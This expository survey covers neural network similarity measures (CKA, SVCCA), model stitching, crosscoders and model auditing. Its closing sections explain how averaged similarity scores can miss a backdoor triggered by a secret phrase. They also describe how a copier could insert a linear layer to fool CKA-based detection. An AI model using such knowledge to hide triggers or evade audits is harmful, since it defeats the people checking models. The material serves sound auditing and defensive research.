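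Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, challenged the link between CKA and function more directly. They took a layer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved one group of points away from the rest, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and the altered copy quickly fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image far enough also caused a large drop. They derived a formula for the value CKA approaches as the points move farther away, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the smaller group's share of the inputs (0.0001 for one image among 10,000). *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise can also suppress CKA between otherwise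 identical representations.

They also trained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA heatmap. They made all layers look alike, or all look different, and accuracy, originally 85.9%, stayed at or above 85.4%. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. In wide residual networks, they replaced the block structure with the heatmap of a narrow network, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

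These results show that the block structure can't be taken as a sign of how well a network works, as Nguyen and colleagues had also concluded from their own training experiments. The block is still more than an artifact of CKA, because the plain-color images and the deleted layers point to real properties of those networks regardless of their CKA values. Similarly, high CKA between early and late transformer layers does not by itself show that transformers solve the task differently from convolutional networks, since a convolutional network can have the same pattern. The attention distances are better evidence of a difference, because Raghu and colleagues measured them without CKA.

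Davari and colleagues did not want to discredit CKA, and they acknowledged that many applications may never involve the changes they made. A fair defense of CKA is that it is meant to compare representations rather than outputs, and their optimization did rearrange the representations by pushing some images of one class far from the others. This defense holds for researchers who train their own networks under controlled conditions, but it is less help to someone auditing a model of unknown origin. Davari and colleagues specifically urged caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown.

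### Can a score identify an architecture?

Neuroscientists use similarity scores to argue that one kind of network resembles the brain more than another. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew. They compared each of these targets with six candidate networks, one of which had the same architecture. CKA gave the matching candidate the highest score for every target. The margin was sometimes small when they sampled 3,000 of the target's neurons, but clear when they used all of them. Natural images separated the candidates better than textures and noise did.

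CKA was much less reliable for the broader question of whether a network used convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, excluding the exact match. The two families did not differ significantly in their similarity to seven layers of a residual network and seven layers of a vision transformer, and scores varied widely within each family.

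Raghu and colleagues knew which networks were transformers, so they did not have to infer the architecture from a score. But they compared only four transformers with two residual networks, and the variation that Han and colleagues found suggests that a different selection could have changed some of the layer-by-layer similarities. The experiment with missing shortcuts is less vulnerable to this problem because it changed one feature and kept the rest of the design fixed.

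### Are networks converging?

CKA was partly a response to CCA's trouble with wide layers, but it has a milder form of the same fault. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. For two layers, each with d independent, equally variable neurons, the expected score on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 neurons, pure noise scores about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. Leaving out each input's similarity to itself corrects this bias. Raghu and her co-authors had used a correction of this kind in their studies of the block structure and of transformers, so the bias probably does not explain their results.

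The bias matters more for claims about how similarity changes with model size. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, and converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It is similar to the universality hypothesis in circuits research but more ambitious, and it concerns whole representations rather than particular features.

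Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways that model size alone can raise similarity scores. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, of which researchers often report only the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that its activations for one image were paired with the other model's activations for a different image. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and set to zero any real score that shuffled data could easily reach.

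After this calibration, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that use all the distances in a representation. The trend remained for measures of local neighborhoods, such as mutual k-nearest neighbors, which counts how many of an input's k nearest neighbors two models share. Chance agreement on this measure is only k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,000 inputs, regardless of layer width. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

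That conclusion is in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two groups of measures differ in what they compare, not only in whether they look at local or global structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can agree on the order of every distance, near and far, and still fall short of a perfect CKA score. If three distances are 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 4 and 9 in another, their order is the same but their proportions are not. A lower CKA score could therefore come from different proportions instead of a lack of global agreement. The contrast between the two groups of measures may also depend on calibrating the best match over layers. The case that raw scores overstated convergence is strong, but exactly what the models share remains unsettled.

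### Choosing a measure

No single measure suits every purpose. Linear CKA has the best record for finding corresponding layers in separately trained convolutional networks. Ding and colleagues' results favor Procrustes distance for judging whether a difference is likely to affect performance. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes another study in which both Procrustes distance and CKA tracked function more closely than CCA measures did. PWCCA was slightly better than Procrustes distance and much better than CKA at detecting deleted components, but researchers can use it only when they have more inputs than neurons.

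Comparisons between models of different sizes need a correction or a shuffled baseline, though nearest-neighbor measures are less sensitive to width. Centered kernel distance is a newer option for small samples, such as brain recordings. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that this distance has an unbiased estimator and that CKA has none. The usual corrections to CKA remove the bias from the parts of the formula, but not from their ratio.

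Davari and colleagues recommended using several measures and stating which notion of similarity each one captures. The inputs need to be chosen just as carefully. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that emphasizes close neighbors needed 30,000. Symmetries among the inputs can also distort the result. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives a four-neuron example in which two versions of one representation have a CKA of 0.82, even though they differ only in an arbitrary angle.

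Researchers can also check a measure against cases where they know the answer. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses two such cases. It tests whether differences between representations correspond to differences between the models' predictions. It also tests whether a measure can tell apart groups of models trained so that they should be alike within each group and different between groups.

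## Model stitching, shared features and model auditing, 2021–2026

Model stitching tests whether one network can use what another has learned, which a similarity score between their activations doesn't show. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network performs well, the late layers can use what the early layers produce.

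### Stitching before and after SVCCA

Stitching is older than SVCCA. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) built hybrid image classifiers, which they called "Franken-CNNs", by replacing the early layers of AlexNet with those of a similar network trained separately on ImageNet. Without a stitching layer between the two parts, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images. With one, the error was 43% when the networks were joined after the first layer, the same as for the original AlexNet, and 50% when they were joined after the fifth. When the early layers came from a network trained to recognize places, the error was 43% when joined after the first layer and 65% after the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to their task.

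In 2017, Raghu and colleagues cited earlier work on stitching among several methods that train an extra network for each comparison, and presented SVCCA as requiring less computation. In 2021, two groups independently returned to stitching because it tests what a representation can do.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined a stitching penalty. Let A be the network that supplies the late layers, r the early layers of another network, and s the stitching layer that joins r to A after A's layer ℓ. Then

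penalty = min over s of error(A after layer ℓ, applied to s(r(x))) − error(A)

If A misclassifies 8% of test images and the best stitched network misclassifies 9%, the penalty is one percentage point. A penalty of zero or below means r works at least as well in A as A's own early layers do. Only s changes during training, and it must be too simple to learn the task by itself. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a layer that mixes the channels at each image position but cannot move information between positions. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one and got a high penalty, especially at deeper layers.

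On CIFAR-10, networks trained from different random starts could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points, although their CKA varied widely and could be close to 0. When one network had learned from labels and the other mostly from unlabeled images, their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty again stayed within 3 points. Stitching can also show which of two networks has the better layers, whereas CKA can only show that they differ. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

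Bansal and colleagues also used stitching to confirm Raghu and her co-authors' finding that earlier layers converge faster. In an experiment similar to freeze training, they trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. Accuracy came within 2% of the original network's.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of training the stitching layer. They first fitted it so that one network's activations matched the other's as closely as possible, but accuracy collapsed at several depths. When they trained the layer to give the right outputs instead, accuracy stayed close to the original at most depths. During this training, CKA between the stitched activations and the ones they replaced fell as performance rose.

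They then stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed, whereas CKA averaged 0.92 across stitches between different residual networks. They also forced the stitching layer to pass everything through 4, 8 or 16 directions. Directions trained for the task gave better accuracy than those that SVD chose for their variance, so the variance cutoff in SVCCA's first step can discard directions that the network needs.

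*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of similarity measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. But the self-stitching experiment shows that stitching can succeed even when CKA is low.

### What a successful stitch can hide

Bansal and colleagues took their results as support for what they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a reason to doubt this. In small residual networks, they could stitch a late layer of one network into a much earlier point of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing a representation that worked in the receiving layers but differed from the one those layers normally received.

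Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks known to rely on different information. One network learned to recognize handwritten digits on randomly colored backgrounds, so only shape was useful. Another learned to classify plain patches of color. Using images where each digit always had its own background color, they stitched the color network into the digit network, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

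A network that saw digits might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained the stitching layer on plain color patches instead. The receiving network had only ever seen gray digits. The hybrid classified the colors with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits. The stitch still worked when they replaced the first network with ten clusters of random numbers, one per class.

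They got similar results with larger networks, but mostly at later layers. An ImageNet classifier stitched into a birdsong recognizer just before its final layer identified ten classes of images with 88% accuracy. The same pair reached only 15% when stitched before the first block. The birdsong network scored 78% on its own task. Random clusters stitched into an ImageNet network scored below 5% at the first two points and at least 97% from the third onward.

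Smith and colleagues think that these stitches succeed because the representations form well-separated clusters, which a simple layer can match to the clusters the receiver expects. When they blurred the random clusters, accuracy fell. Bansal and colleagues' control used an untrained network, which probably had no such clusters, so it could not have exposed the problem. Successful stitches in the early layers of networks trained on natural images are harder to explain this way, and remain better evidence of similar representations. However, Smith and colleagues note that longer training might have made some of their failed early stitches work. A failed stitch is generally ambiguous, because training may have missed a suitable layer.

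*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading results to the standard procedure ignoring each network's invariances, the input changes that don't affect it. A digit network, for example, should be unaffected by background color, and a color network by the digit. The paper says that stitching for correct outputs is sometimes too lenient, and that matching activations directly is sometimes too strict because it penalizes differences that later layers ignore. As a compromise, it proposes training the hybrid to reproduce the receiving network's activations from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer.

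The objection matters for audits because networks often learn shortcuts, such as recognizing an object by its usual background. A successful stitch does not rule out that only one of the models relies on a shortcut.

### Finding the features that models share

Sparse autoencoders can help describe what two models have in common, which a stitching penalty or a CKA score does not do. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. For activations x, it computes feature values f = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets most values to zero, and rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features. It is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few active features. Researchers can then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Since there can be many more features than neurons, the method can separate features in superposition,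 which CCA cannot do.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SVCCA to the directions of sparse autoencoder features instead of to activations. They ran the same text through two language models, paired each feature in one with the most correlated feature in the other, and compared the paired directions using SVCCA. A high score means the features have a similar geometric arrangement in both models.

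The score was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two Google models of different sizes. Random pairs scored 0.009. Middle layers matched best. Groups of features with related meanings also scored well between two small Pythia models, with 0.83 for emotions and 0.72 for countries. Countries scored only 0.39 between two Gemma models, which was not significantly above chance.

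These scores cover only selected features from each model. Lan and colleagues discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, or had no keyword in common, and usually kept about 20%. The models they compared were also closely related and split text into words in the same way. The scores also need to be compared with the random baseline, because CCA finds chance matches more easily when there are few rows. In the Pythia test, shuffled pairs scored 0.05 for a group of 228 features and 0.15 for a group of 24.

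Lan and colleagues acknowledge that many features are specific to one autoencoder, and that earlier studies found the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a paper on how autoencoders depend on their random initialization, takes its title from the contrast between individual features and the spaces they span. Li and colleagues had drawn a similar contrast between single neurons and groups of neurons.

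Another way to test universality is to make several models use the same features. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), researchers mapped the activations of four language models into a common space and trained one autoencoder with 32,768 features on them. The autoencoder left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained in those four models, and 11% in a fifth, OLMo. For 590 candidate features, the researchers compared the inputs that activated each feature most in different models. The median overlap (shared inputs divided by all inputs in either set) was 0.57, which means that about 73% of each set appears in the other if the sets are equally large. The agreement is considerable, but the 590 features are a small share of the total.

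Crosscoders are designed for comparing models as well as layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them at Anthropic, and Chris Olah was a co-author. A crosscoder combines the activations of two models into one list of feature values, then rebuilds both models' activations from it. Each feature i therefore has one value per input but two directions, dᴬ in model A and dᴮ in model B. Their relative lengths indicate where the feature belongs:

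R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means only model A uses the feature, a value near 0 means only model B uses it, and a value near 0.5 means they share it.

Shared features are usually easier to find than differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to activate very often and mix several meanings. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one that uses only some of its parts for each input. The results suggest that standard crosscoders overestimate what such different models share. Some features classified as shared based on their R values pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

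Raghu's influence on this research is easiest to document where others cite or reuse her methods. Both stitching papers of 2021 discuss SVCCA, Csiszárik and colleagues computed it in their experiments, and Lan and colleagues adapted it to a new kind of data. Crosscoders developed from sparse autoencoders and the study of superposition, although Lindsey and colleagues include aggregate measures of representation similarity in the history of comparing networks. A crosscoder feature, with one direction in each model, resembles a CCA pair. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through training, much as SVCCA was used to follow layers. These resemblances do not by themselves establish that one method led to the other.

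### Auditing a model by comparison

Auditors can often compare a model with an earlier version of it or with a similar model. The simplest approach is to compute a similarity score between the versions before and after a change and treat a high score as reassuring. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a case where this would have failed, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks and found that CKA, a similarity score, stayed constant while accuracy on earlier tasks dropped drastically.

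A low similarity score can also mislead, and someone could produce one deliberately. Csiszárik and colleagues warn that their analysis could help a malicious user avoid detection based on similarity. For example, someone who copied a model could insert a linear layer like the one in the self-stitching experiment to make the copy look less like the original under CKA. Plain CCA would still give a perfect match, because invertible linear changes don't affect it.

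Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and looked for unknown differences between separately developed models. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ordinary crosscoders favor shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and prevented these from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats.

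Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. To test these features, they strengthened or weakened them while the models generated text. Changing the Qwen feature turned censorship on sensitive Chinese topics on or off, and strengthening the Llama feature led the model to assert American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. These interventions are stronger evidence than a similarity score because they connect a specific difference between models to behavior.

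It is harder to show that a feature is truly exclusive to one model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, the new crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one. It also usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit because missing a difference is worse.

For the real models, they used stitching as an independent check. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then applied the original direction in the first model and the translated one in the second, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. Features from the new crosscoder's exclusive groups failed to transfer more often than the features that looked most exclusive in a standard crosscoder.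 But a transfer may also fail because the map is poor. They fitted the map by matching activations directly, the approach that can be too strict, so some of these features may be less exclusive than they appear.

Anthropic has also used model comparison on its own systems. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the company used it in the system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviors related to awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

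### How an average hides a rare behavior

An auditor may be looking for a behavior that appears only in response to an unusual trigger, such as a secret phrase. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, each with a value of +1 or −1 on every one of 10,000 inputs, in equal numbers. A modified copy of the model is identical except that one direction has the opposite sign on the 10 inputs that contain the trigger. The correlation for that direction is

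(9,990 − 10) / 10,000 = 0.998

and the mean over all the directions is

(99 + 0.998) / 100 = 0.99998

CKA would be about 0.99996. By either score, the models would look practically the same, although the copy might do something dangerous on those 10 inputs. SVCCA could miss the difference. If the altered direction had 1% less variance than each of the other 99, those 99 would account for just over 99% of the total, so the variance cutoff would remove the altered direction and the score would be exactly 1.

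Adding more inputs of the same kind does not help. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, the expected correlation stays at 0.998 however many inputs the auditor uses. A smaller sample may not include the trigger, which would happen about 37% of the time with 1,000 random inputs.

An auditor who suspects what the trigger is can choose better inputs. With 1,000 inputs, half of them containing the trigger, the correlation for the altered direction drops to 0. The mean is still 0.99, so the auditor should check the lowest correlations as well as the mean. The set also needs ordinary inputs, because if every input contained the trigger, the altered direction would have the opposite sign throughout, and CCA would score that as a perfect match. Twenty well-chosen inputs would be too few, because CCA needs more inputs than directions.

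Methods that compare concepts avoid some of the averaging and are meant to describe what differs between models as well as how much. A crosscoder can represent a rare difference as a separate feature, and a person can then read the inputs that activate it. For vision models, Lan and colleagues point to work by Kondapaneni and colleagues (2025), who identified visual concepts that models share and others unique to one model.

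Crosscoders still depend on their training data. If a trigger never appears in the training text, no feature can represent the response to it. A very rare trigger adds little to the reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the crosscoder to learn a feature for it. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data, every type of crosscoder they tested learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones.
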